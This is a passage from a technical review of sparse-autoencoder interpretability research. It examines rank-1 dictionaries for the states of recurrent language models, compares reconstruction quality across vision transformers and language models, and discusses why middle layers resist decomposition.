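The forget gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the whole state, and the bracketed term erases some of what the state held under the current key. If $\alpha_t = 0.9$, $\beta_t = 1$ and the new token writes $(5, 5)$ under the key $(1, 0)$, the first row changes from $(2, 3)$ to $(5, 5)$ and the second row shrinks to $(3.6, -0.9)$.

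An ordinary SAE that treated the state as one long vector could use any matrix as a direction, including ones that no single write could produce. WriteSAE restricts each direction, which Young calls an atom, to an outer product $a b^\top$. For the 128-by-128 states in Qwen3.5-0.8B, each atom then needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384. Young trained dictionaries of 2,048 atoms, with 32 active at a time, to reconstruct the accumulated state. At the main test site, one head in layer 9, only 316 of the atoms were ever active on held-out text.

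### Replacing a write

Young tested the atoms by substituting them for the model's own writes. At a position where the dictionary is active, the test replaces the write with the strongest atom and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. It then compares this change with the change caused by deleting the write.

In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the atom changed the probabilities less than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, spread over one head in each of three layers. The layer 9 part of that figure comes from eight selected atoms, but a wider test of 87 atoms there averaged 89.8%. Other heads in the layer averaged 89.3%. In Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, the atom changed the probabilities less than deletion did at 88.1% of positions.

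Beating deletion is a fairly easy test. At the typical position in Qwen3.5-0.8B, deletion caused 1.55 times the KL divergence that replacement with the atom did, so the atom undid only about a third of the damage. In Mamba-2, the median KL divergence was 0.97 with the atom and 1.62 with deletion. An atom that is too weak can also beat deletion. If a write has length 1 and the atom's cosine similarity with it is $c$, inserting the atom reduces the squared error whenever the atom's length is below $2c$. With a similarity of only 0.1, any atom shorter than 0.2 reduces the error.

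At least one atom seems to have done less damage than deletion because it was inserted so weakly. Its similarity with the model's writes was about 0.01, yet it beat deletion 94% of the time. When Young scaled it up to the length of a real write, it did about 13 times as much damage as deletion. But most atoms probably weren't this weak, because random atoms inserted at the same strengths did clearly more damage than deletion in both models. The learned directions therefore preserve something that later tokens use.

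Young also derived a formula for how an atom should change a token's score:

$$\Delta\,\text{score} \approx G\,(a \cdot q)\,(b \cdot u)$$

Here $G$ is the share of the atom that survives the forget gates, $q$ is the later query, and $u$ is the direction in which the model's output layer reads out that token. The formula explained 98% of the variance in measured changes for Qwen3.5-0.8B. That figure is much less impressive because, according to the appendix, $G$ was fitted separately for each prompt, atom and token, although the main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters. When Young used the formula to choose new directions in advance, it predicted the sign of the change 84.6% of the time, but the predicted sizes correlated with the measured sizes at only 0.16. The formula failed on Mamba-2 and on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

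The replacement test failed on the larger Qwen model too. Atoms beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, no better than chance. Young argues that too little training didn't cause the failure, because this dictionary had a lower squared error than the smaller model's. But raw squared errors from two models aren't comparable unless their states have the same variance. Young's preferred explanation is more convincing. The dictionary learns to reconstruct the whole state, which contains many old writes, and nothing in its training rewards it for matching the latest one.

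Some atoms in the 4B model could still be used to change its output. In layer 9, strengthening the atoms most active at sentence boundaries reduced the number of line breaks in generated text from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening random atoms increased the number slightly. A similar attempt in layer 12 to change how often the model used proper nouns had no effect.

The atoms depend heavily on the random seed. Fewer than 1% matched an atom from another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9, far below the overlap between runs of transformer SAEs. Part of the gap arises because the threshold is stricter for rank-1 matrices. Their similarity is the product of the similarities of their two pairs of vectors, so reaching 0.9 takes about 0.95 for each pair. Even so, with so few matches, there is little reason to regard individual atoms as the model's own units of memory.

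### Does the rank of the write matter?

According to Young, the models differ because atoms align best with a model's writes when those writes have rank 1. The table gives Young's rank labels, the median cosine similarity between atoms and writes, and the replacement results. DeltaNet is Gated DeltaNet without the forget gate, and GLA (gated linear attention) is another recurrent design.

| Model | Type of write | Alignment | Atom beats deletion |
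|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, Qwen3.5-0.8B | Rank 1 | 0.262 | 92.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet, Qwen3.5-4B | Rank 1 | 0.152 | 48% |
| Gated DeltaNet, Qwen3.5-27B | Rank 1 | 0.085 | Not reported |
| DeltaNet, 1.3B | Rank 1 | 0.997 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | Rank 2 | 0.180 | 45.3% |
| Mamba-2, 370M | Diagonal | 0.058 | 88.1% |
| GLA, 1.3B | Diagonal | 0.110 | Not reported |

The alignment figures overstate how well aligned the dictionaries are, because they cover only the atoms that Young had already classed as well aligned (217 of 2,048 in Mamba-2). The figures also come from a single head in each model.

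A more basic problem is that Mamba-2's write has rank 1 as well. Each head has a 128-by-64 state, and a token adds $\Delta B_n x_p$ to the entry in row $n$ and column $p$. With $\Delta = 1$, $B = (1, 2)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the write is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Diagonal" describes how Mamba-2's old state decays, not what the model writes to the state. If the rank of the write determined alignment, Mamba-2's alignment should have been close to Gated DeltaNet's, but it was the lowest of all.

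The other rows don't support the explanation either. Alignment in Gated DeltaNet was two-thirds lower in the largest Qwen model than in the smallest, although both use the same write rule. RWKV-7, with its rank-2 writes, had higher alignment than both larger Qwen models. DeltaNet's 0.997 is based on only six atoms, from a dictionary with 128 active at a time. With 64 active, the figure was 0.218, based on two atoms, and with 32 there were no well-aligned atoms.

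Alignment also doesn't predict whether a replacement works. Replacement worked only in Mamba-2, which has almost no alignment, and not in DeltaNet, where alignment is almost perfect. Within Mamba-2, the correlation between an atom's alignment and its success rate was 0.008. Young concludes that atoms beat deletion in RWKV-7 too, but the paper's own figure of 45.3% contradicts this.

How quickly a model forgets may matter more than rank. DeltaNet never shrinks its old state, so each new write soon becomes a small part of a large total. One direction held 98% of the variance in the state Young examined, and the dictionary's atoms apparently learned this long-run average. In a model that forgets quickly, recent writes make up more of the state, so a dictionary trained on the state is more likely to learn them. This would account for DeltaNet's failure but not the 4B model's, since that model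 has a forget gate. Comparing heads that forget quickly with heads that forget slowly in the same model would test this directly.

The rank-1 restriction made little difference in Gated DeltaNet. Young also trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and kept only the strongest rank-1 part of its reconstruction. Replacements from this SAE beat deletion 91.4% of the time, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE on the same positions. In an earlier version of the test on Mamba-2, WriteSAE scored higher, 83% to 76%.

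The restriction also reduces accuracy more in some layers than in others. In layers 1 and 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, reconstruction error was at most 8% higher with rank-1 atoms than with unrestricted ones, but in layer 17 it was 75% higher. The strongest direction in the state was about 12 times as large as the second in layer 1, 7 times in layer 9 and 3 times in layer 17. In this model, states in deeper layers are further from rank 1, even though every write has the same form.

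## How do vision networks compare with language models?

Vision transformers probably don't need many more active latents than language models. An early comparison suggested a roughly tenfold difference, but much of it came from how the researchers trained the SAEs. In a later test with about 30 active latents per patch, SAEs on twelve vision transformers had lower FVUs than similarly sparse SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. But outlier patches make many of the vision scores look better than they should. There is also much less evidence about convolutional networks, the older kind of vision model.

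### From pixels to activations

OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together so that an image and its caption would get similar vectors. One version of the image encoder, CLIP-B/32, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Each patch has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. A linear map turns these into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a vector for the patch's position. The sum is the starting value of that patch's residual stream.

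The model also adds a CLS (class) token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and collects information from the patches through attention. After the last layer, CLIP uses only the CLS token to produce the vector that it compares with captions.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position. Each filter produces one number per position, and the numbers from all filters at one position form a vector. An SAE can be applied to this vector much as it is to a patch token in a vision transformer. In early layers, the vector depends only on a small area of the image, and this area grows with depth as later filters combine neighbouring positions. A patch in a vision transformer can attend to the whole image from the first layer. Convolutional networks also usually apply ReLU to each filter's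 output separately, which distinguishes individual coordinates from other directions in the vector space, as in a transformer's MLP.

### Active latents per patch in CLIP

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports results from sparse autoencoders with 49,152 latents, trained on every layer of CLIP-B/32's residual stream. More than 500 latents were active per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 Small, at what the paper calls comparable explained variance. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 300 to 700 per patch. The number of active latents was highest in the centre of the image, where photographs usually have their subject.

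The evaluation tables in *Prisma* mostly show even higher numbers. These results are for SAEs with an L1 penalty, and layers are numbered from 0 to 11. One set of SAEs was trained on all tokens and another on patches only.

| Layer | All tokens: average L0 | All tokens: L0 of CLS | All tokens: explained variance | Patches only: L0 | Patches only: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 | 98.6% | 989 | 99% |
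| 2 | 718 | 10 | 90.6% | 1,008 | 99% |
| 4 | 2,068 | 157 | 98.0% | 965 | 99% |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 | 98.2% | 1,007 | 99% |
| 8 | 1,571 | 791 | 98.2% | 965 | 99% |
| 10 | 1,293 | 1,010 | 98.4% | 89 | 72% |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 | 98.4% | 829 | 99% |

The CLS token has a low L0 in early layers because it has not yet collected much information about the image. Its L0 rises steeply from the middle of the network and is close to the average for all tokens by the end.

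Explained variance in the vision networks isn't really comparable with that in GPT-2 Small, where it fell from 99% at the first block to about 91% at the eleventh. This matters because explaining the last few percentage points takes many more latents. At the MLP output of CLIP's layer 0, the steering study's SAEs explained 89% of the variance with 57 latents, 94% with 160 and 99% with 598.

It is fairer to compare the two models at the same L0. With 64 active latents, TopK SAEs explained between 68% and 83% of the variance in CLIP's layers 1 to 11. The GPT-2 Small SAEs released in 2024 explained 93% at block 8 with 65 active latents. CLIP's SAEs had twice as many latents and a design that usually reconstructs better, so CLIP-B/32 does seem harder to reconstruct than GPT-2 Small. (Outliers could have inflated either model's score.)

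However, many of the hundreds of latents probably weren't needed. Outside layer 10, the SAEs trained only on patches had a sparsity penalty of at most $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which gave them almost no incentive to use fewer latents. At layer 10, the penalty was $10^{-4}$ and L0 fell to 89, but explained variance also fell to 72%.

The inefficiency of these SAEs is clearer for the CLS token. SAEs with an L1 penalty used between 314 and 935 latents for it, depending on the layer. TopK SAEs with 64 latents were never more than one percentage point behind in explained variance, and in the last layer they explained 84% of the variance, compared with 65% for the L1 SAEs. The high latent counts therefore reflect how the L1 SAEs were trained more than how many latents the CLS token requires.

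### Dividing by the number of patches

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks after adjusting for the number of tokens. CLIP-B/32 processes about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens, about 20 times as many. Dividing CLIP's 500 latents by 20 gives 25, which is within GPT-2's range.

This calculation compares whole inputs. An image with 50 patches and 500 active latents per patch has 25,000 latent activations in total, about as many as a 1,024-token text with 25 per token. The totals may be useful for comparing how much an image and a long text contain. But L0 is the number of latents needed to describe one vector, and having more vectors in the input doesn't reduce it.

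The result also depends on text length. GPT-2's limit is 1,024 tokens, but the SAEs in the comparison used 128-token passages, according to Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page. At that length, the adjusted figure for CLIP is $500 \times 50/128 \approx 195$, still well above GPT-2's range. GPT-2's own L0 might be the same in both calculations.

A similar adjustment is even harder to justify for the CLS token, because this token is a single vector. An SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, had 122,631 latents active on it at once. Joseph and colleagues divide this figure by the number of patches to get 479, and then by about 4 to match GPT-2's token count, which gives 120.

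Another suggested explanation, which is easier to test, is that an image patch may contain more information than a text token. If so, smaller patches should need fewer latents at the same fidelity.

### Loss in CLIP and DINO

Joseph and colleagues also found that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions sometimes lowered the model's classification loss. Among the SAEs on CLIP's residual stream, the effect was largest for the TopK SAE on the CLS token in the last layer, where loss recovered was 103%.

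That percentage comes from a very small change in loss. The loss was 6.7622 on clean activations, 6.7578 on the reconstructions, and 6.9086 with the activation deleted. Guessing uniformly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.908$, so by this measure the unmodified CLIP was barely better than chance, which is implausible for a model that classifies ImageNet well.

The likely explanation is a missing scale factor. CLIP scores each class by the cosine similarity between its caption and the image, and normally multiplies these similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities. Without that scaling, if the correct class has a similarity of 0.30 and the others average 0.15, the loss is about $6.908 + 0.15 - 0.30 = 6.758$, almost exactly the reported value. The unscaled loss hardly changes even when the model picks a different class, so the near-perfect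 loss recovered in most CLIP layers is weak evidence of fidelity.

The results for DINO, a vision transformer that Meta trained on images without labels, don't have this problem. Its clean loss was 1.885, and deletion raised it to about 7. Reconstructing layer 2 raised the loss to 2.006, and reconstructing layer 7 lowered it to 1.869. The improvement at layer 7 may be real, but as with the diffusion language models, a lower loss doesn't make the reconstruction more faithful.

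### Twelve encoders at the same sparsity

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on twelve vision transformers, with about 30 active latents per patch. Each dictionary had 32 latents per dimension. The models come from four families with different training objectives. CLIP and SigLIP2 learned from images paired with text, DINOv2 from images alone, and DeiT3 from images with class labels.

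The table also includes 1 − cos², calculated from the average cosine similarity. This is the squared error that remains after rescaling a reconstruction to the best possible length, as a share of the activation's squared length.

| Encoder | Layer | FVU | Cosine similarity | 1 − cos² | FVU on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-B | 12 (last) | 0.030 | 0.948 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| DINOv2-B | 11 | 0.039 | 0.911 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
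| SigLIP2-L | 24 (last) | 0.042 | 0.925 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| DINOv2-G | 40 (last) | 0.062 | 0.912 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Last | 0.099 | 0.923 | 0.15 | 0.021 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336 pixels | Last | 0.115 | 0.913 | 0.17 | 0.028 |
| DINOv2-L | 23 | 0.115 | 0.917 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| SigLIP2-G | 27 (last) | 0.116 | 0.918 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| DeiT3-S | 10 | 0.123 | 0.941 | 0.11 | 0.081 |
| DeiT3-L | 18 | 0.170 | 0.930 | 0.14 | 0.096 |
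| CLIP-L/14 | Last | 0.176 | 0.873 | 0.24 | 0.042 |
| DeiT3-B | 9 | 0.215 | 0.900 | 0.19 | 0.101 |

FVU and cosine similarity rank some encoders in opposite orders. DINOv2-B has a much lower FVU than DeiT3-S (0.039 versus 0.123), but it also has a lower cosine similarity (0.911 versus 0.941), which means a worse match in direction. Outlier patches probably explain this. The SAE for DINOv2-B reconstructs them almost perfectly, and they make up a large share of the variance because their vectors are so long. They hardly affect average cosine similarity because they are few and it counts every patch equally.

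For a typical patch in DINOv2-B, the error is therefore probably closer to 17% than to 4%. The twelve encoders are also more alike than their FVUs suggest, since FVU varies sevenfold, from 0.030 to 0.215, while 1 − cos² varies by a factor of about 2.4. The three DINOv2 models have almost the same 1 − cos², although their FVUs differ threefold. However, a shared component can inflate cosine similarity, so an FVU computed without outliers would be the best basis for a ranking.

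These results also make the contrast with language models look less fundamental, since whether images seem harder or easier to reconstruct than text depends heavily on the models compared. In the earlier comparison of language models, SAEs with 29 to 42 active latents had FVUs between 0.23 and 0.42 on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. All twelve vision encoders had lower FVUs, although many of their dictionaries were larger in proportion to the activations.

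The CLIP models also provide a partial test of the patch-size explanation. Two use the same architecture and 14-pixel patches, but one takes images 224 pixels wide and the other 336. The higher resolution increases the number of patches from 256 to 576, so each covers a smaller part of the scene. FVU fell from 0.176 to 0.115, and 1 − cos² fell from 0.24 to 0.17. Smaller pieces of an image may be easier to describe with a few latents, though this is only one pair of models. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) allowed more latents for the model with smaller patches, 256 for CLIP-B/16 and 64 for CLIP-B/32, but it set those limits in advance and its SAEs read only the CLS token.

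### Training objective

We can't use these scores to isolate the effect of the training objective. FVU varies almost fourfold within SigLIP2 and threefold within DINOv2, even though the models in each family share an objective. Ro and colleagues also read different layers in different models, from three-quarters of the way through DeiT3-B to the last layer of SigLIP2.

The number of active SAE latents can differ greatly between layers. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on two layers of DINOv2-B with the same sparsity penalty. L0 was 552 at layer 6 and 76 at layer 11, though the dictionary at layer 11 was also half the size. Li divided all activations at a layer by one constant, so outliers at layer 11 may also have lowered L0 by shrinking the activations of ordinary patches, making their latents less likely to become active.

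The training objective may matter more for whether a patch's activation describes that patch. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li et al., 2026) tested this by mapping patch tokens into the residual stream of a Gemma 2 chat model and reading them with SAEs trained on text. For latents that matched an object in the image, such as "cat", the patch with the strongest activation was inside the object's bounding box in 93% of cases for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA (a model that learns to predict hidden parts of an image) and 20% for CLIP.

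Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's low score to its training objective, which rewards a good summary of the whole image. This is plausible because CLIP compares only the CLS token with the caption, so training doesn't directly reward patch representations that describe their own part of the image. But the encoders also differ in their training data, and CLIP did better when paired with a larger Gemma model. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee localisation, since an SAE could reconstruct a CLIP patch of empty wall accurately and still have an active "cat" latent there.

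### Outlier patches

Vision transformers tend to produce outlier patches in uniform areas of an image, such as a plain background. Earlier work summarised by Ro and colleagues found that these patches lose much of their local detail and instead hold information about the whole image.

Ro and colleagues tested how much a patch's own content determines whether it becomes an outlier. They took two crops of each image, shifted by one patch, so that the overlapping patches had identical pixels. They then compared the attention those patches received from the CLS token in each crop. In DINOv2-B, the attention on outliers would have had to move an average of 7.0 patches to match between the crops, compared with 0.6 for the other patches. In CLIP-B/16, the figures were 5.4 and 2.5. Whether a patch becomes an outlier therefore depends strongly on its position and surroundings.

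SAEs also use fewer latents for outliers, typically 7 to 20, compared with 30 for the average patch. The low error with so few latents suggests that much of an outlier's length lies along a few common directions. Any information about the particular image could still be in the small remainder, and losing it would barely raise FVU.

The latents that matter most for local content are mostly active away from outliers. Ro and colleagues divided latents into stable ones, whose location stayed fixed between the two crops, and jumping ones, whose location changed. The jumping latents were far more active on outliers. They then trained linear classifiers on CLIP-B/16's activations to label every part of an image. Removing the jumping latents left the score almost unchanged, at 26.0 compared with 25.9, while removing the stable ones reduced it to 11.7. An FVU dominated by outliers is therefore a poor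 measure of reconstruction for the activations this task depends on.

### Trained latents against random ones

Korznikov and colleagues also compared the *Prisma* SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP-B/32 with untrained SAEs of the same design. From both, they selected latents that were active less than 0.1% of the time and displayed images that activated them to different degrees. In layers 3 and 9, some trained latents showed clearer concepts than the untrained ones, but many trained latents in layers 5 and 7 were still ambiguous.

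This is weak evidence about any of the four layers, because it relies on looking at selected images, without scores or blind ratings. CLIP tends to give similar images similar activations, so even a random direction can pick out a group of images that look alike. People are also good at finding a common theme in a group when they expect one. And a trained latent can look ambiguous because it represents something hard to name, such as a texture or a spatial arrangement.

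The steering study by Joseph and colleagues gives some evidence that layers 5 and 7 do contain useful latents. On Waterbirds, a set of artificial images showing land birds and waterbirds against land or water, CLIP relied partly on the background and classified only 22% of the hardest group correctly. Removing layer 5 latents associated with the background raised this to 37%. At layer 7, removing latents associated with blond hair improved gender classification in the hardest group of a celebrity dataset from 78% to 84%. The researchers chose the latents that gave the best results on validation images, but removing random latents at layer 5 made no difference.

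*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) measured how well SAE latents from all layers of DINOv2 covered broad categories of objects. Only 479 of 491,520 latents, about one in a thousand, scored above 0.99. This was still clearly better than chance, since only 6 of the same number of random vectors scored that high. None of the model's 61,440 original coordinates did.

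Reconstruction distinguishes trained SAEs from random ones less sharply. Li compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random. At layer 11 of SigLIP, Google's predecessor to SigLIP2, the ordinary SAEs left 9.6% of the variance unexplained with 223 active latents. The SAEs with random decoders left 14.0% unexplained with 929. SAEs trained on random noise with the same covariance as SigLIP's activations left 10.6%. All these SAEs had the same sparsity penalty rather than the same L0, so the errors alone don't show how much the learned directions helped.

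Li's main test separates them much better. It takes a latent from one SAE, finds its closest match in an SAE trained from another seed, and removes each from the encoder in turn. The pair passes if the two removals change the encoder's output in nearly the same way. More precisely, if $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the two changes, it requires

$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25$$

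where the sums run over a set of held-out images. For example, a match that causes the same change at half the strength just passes.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second SAE had a random decoder. Li also shuffled the encoders of trained SAEs so that each latent kept its direction but became active on different patches. The decoder directions in these pairs had perfect cosine similarity, but none of the pairs passed, so matching directions are not enough to show that two latents have the same effect. A pass doesn't prove that a latent is one of the network's own features, but it is much better evidence than a set of similar-looking images.

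### Recovering images from activations

Researchers were inverting vision networks long before they applied SAEs to them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from a random image $x$ and adjusted its pixels until its activations $\Phi(x)$ matched a target $\Phi_0$ from one layer:

$$\min_x \; \frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + \lambda R(x)$$

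The term $R(x)$ penalises images that look unnatural, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ too much. In a convolutional network similar to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the convolutional layers gave recognisable copies of the original photograph that became blurrier with depth. The final layers gave images with similar objects and parts, but often in different places.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to predict the image from the activations. They recovered colours and rough outlines from AlexNet's last layers, and even from its class probabilities. The last layers therefore contained more information about colour and position than the first method recovered. Because the second network was trained with squared error, it predicts an average of the images that fit the activation,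 so its results are blurry where those images differ. As in language models, the choice of method affects how much information seems to disappear with depth.

Unlike a recovered prompt, which is either exactly right or not, a recovered image can be close to the original without matching every pixel. The theorem about language models relies on a finite set of possible prompts, so it doesn't apply directly to images whose pixel values vary continuously. CLIP-B/32 loses some of that detail at the start, because it maps each patch's 3,072 colour values linearly to 768 numbers, which must give many different patches the same vector. CLIP-B/16's patches have only $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ colour values, so the same loss isn't inevitable there.

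In vision transformers, recovery also varies between patches in the same layer. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, trained simple models to reconstruct a patch's pixels from its token. As Ro and colleagues describe, outlier tokens gave poor reconstructions and poor predictions of the patch's position, yet they were better than ordinary patch tokens for classifying the whole image. Averaging recovery over a layer would hide this difference. The test also uses only one token at a time, so other tokens might still contain the pixel information that an outlier has lost.

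### SAEs on convolutional networks

The few SAE results on convolutional networks are mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* tested whether SAEs help classify images that differ from the training data. The SAE for a ResNet, a widely used convolutional network, did worse than its baseline, while DINOv2 did best of the models tested. The test measured usefulness for classification, so it doesn't show that the ResNet's activations are harder to reconstruct.

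The most informative example comes from InceptionV1, Google's 2014 convolutional network. Researchers had found neurons in its early layers that respond to curves at particular orientations, but some orientations had no known neuron. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on those layers and found latents for some of the missing orientations. Researchers could already infer from the known neurons what the missing detectors should respond to, so this is better evidence of real features than a theme that someone notices only after looking at the images.

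## Why do middle layers and some components resist decomposition?

The best-supported explanation is that deeper activations contain more information, so a fixed number of latents captures a smaller share of it. But this leaves much of the error unexplained, and it doesn't show why middle layers are the hardest to decompose in some models but the easiest of the three depths tested in Llama-3.1-8B. Other possible causes are the shape of the features, how a network spreads them across layers, the kind of units SAEs are designed to find, and how researchers train SAEs.

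### Too few active latents

If a network has about 50 features active at one layer and 100 at a deeper one, an SAE with an L0 of 50 can describe the first activation well but has to leave out about half of the features in the second. If this explanation is right, hard layers should catch up when their SAEs can use more latents, and an image patch with a lot in it should need more latents than a word.

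The scores for Gemma 2 2B fit the first prediction fairly well. Roughly doubling L0 at layers 12 and 22 lowered content FVU from 0.30 to 0.26, which closed about two-thirds of the gap with layer 6.

But the same numbers rule out the simplest version of the explanation, in which layer 12 activations are sums of equally strong, perpendicular features. If 40 latents leave 30% of the variance unexplained, there would be about 57 features in total, so 82 latents should explain all the variance. Instead, they left 26% unexplained. Either the missing features are individually very weak, or much of the remainder isn't sparse.

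The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 also suggests that error falls slowly as more latents are active. At the rate it gives between 32 and 128 active latents, halving the error would take nearly 100 times as many, and the code would no longer be usefully sparse.

Lower error at higher L0 doesn't show that the SAE has found more features, because extra latents reduce the error even when the activations are pure noise. Showing that it has found more would require a separate count of the features active at each depth.

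### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides such a count for one kind of feature, the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final-layer stream at that position and later ones. It averages this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

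$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. Pushing an activation along the direction for "orange" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "orange" now or later. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the lens's top word at a range of layers.

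To count active concepts, the paper rebuilds each activation from a growing number of these directions and stops when another one helps no more than a random direction would. The count is close to zero in the first third of the network, then rises and typically levels off at about 25. The directions carry lasting, abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth, and the paper calls these layers the workspace. In the last few layers, the top word is usually the next token.

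The lens might fail in early layers, which would make the lower boundary an artefact, so the paper also tested for the boundary without the lens. It mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the mixture. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of depth onwards, it stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The boundary therefore seems to be real, at least in Sonnet 4.5. It is more gradual in some models, and measuring only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is.

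So a distinct middle band exists, but it extends too far to explain why the exact middle would be hardest. In the earlier comparison of five models, the early layers were at about a fifth to a quarter of the depth, the middle ones near half and the late ones at about 85%. If those models resemble Claude, the middle and late layers both lie inside the band and should be harder than the early layer. This is true of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, but in Llama-3.1-8B the middle layer was easier than the early one.

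The verbalizable concepts also take up too little variance to account for most of the error directly. Their share was never more than 10% above that of random directions. Losing all of them would raise an SAE's FVU by only about 0.10, while content FVU at the middle layers of the five models was between 0.27 and 0.38. Most SAE latents lie outside this set of directions, and the paper found that these latents mainly represent low-level syntax and bookkeeping. The abstract ideas people associate with middle layers may therefore be a small part of what SAEs fail to reconstruct there.

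### Intrinsic dimension

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of dimensions that can describe a dataset with minimal loss of information. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because a single angle locates any point on it, even though the circle spans a two-dimensional plane and may sit in a 768-dimensional space.

A common estimator, TWO-NN, needs only the distances from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the $d$-th power of its radius. If the points are spread evenly, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches to the second-nearest. The chance that it lies within $r_2/m$ is therefore $m^{-d}$, which gives

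$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > m\right) = m^{-d}$$

The median ratio in $d$ dimensions is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.035 for twenty. Researchers can find $d$ by fitting this curve to the ratios they observe.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension change with depth in a fairly regular way. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) studied transformers for proteins and images. In the iGPT image models, intrinsic dimension peaked at 28 in the medium-sized model and 32 in the large one, then returned to about its value at the input. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found a peak in the intermediate layers of every language model it analysed. The peak was much lower on random text and absent in untrained models, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. Probes for syntax and meaning also began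 to do reasonably well at about that depth.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) replicated the expansion and later contraction in six language models. The intrinsic dimension of the activations peaked at about 19 to 22 in every model, although the width of the residual stream ranged from 768 to 2,048. The peak dimension was therefore only 1% to 3% of the width.

Sparse reconstruction should be harder where intrinsic dimension peaks, because a fixed number of latents must cover more independent variation. This may be the same explanation as saying that more features are active. If an activation is a sum of $k$ features whose strengths vary independently, the possible activations around it fill $k$ dimensions. With enough data, TWO-NN would estimate the intrinsic dimension as $k$.

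But a peak of about 20 is hard to reconcile with SAE results. If activations lay in a single flat region of 20 dimensions, a code with 40 active latents could rebuild them exactly. They might instead lie on a curved surface, or on many flat pieces that point in different directions. The estimate may also be too low, since it assumes that each activation has close neighbours. In 20 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a million times as much data. The choice of tokens also matters, since *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* measures only the last token of each prompt, whereas SAEs train on nearly every token.

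The more serious objection to this explanation is that language models seem to have the peak quite generally, but the middle layers are hardest for SAEs in only some of them. Outliers can't account for the mismatch, because the comparison uses content FVU and a few distant tokens hardly affect distances between neighbours.

Convolutional networks would be a good test of whether this geometry causes SAE error. In transformers, an activation's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer along with intrinsic dimension. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* cites earlier work reporting that in deep convolutional networks, the neighbours change substantially only in the last layers. If the geometry does cause SAE error, the layers that are hard to decompose should be near the end of a convolutional network.

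### Curved features and dark matter

An SAE gives each latent one fixed direction, and some concepts don't fit that format. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Liao and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Changing an activation's position on the circle changed how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

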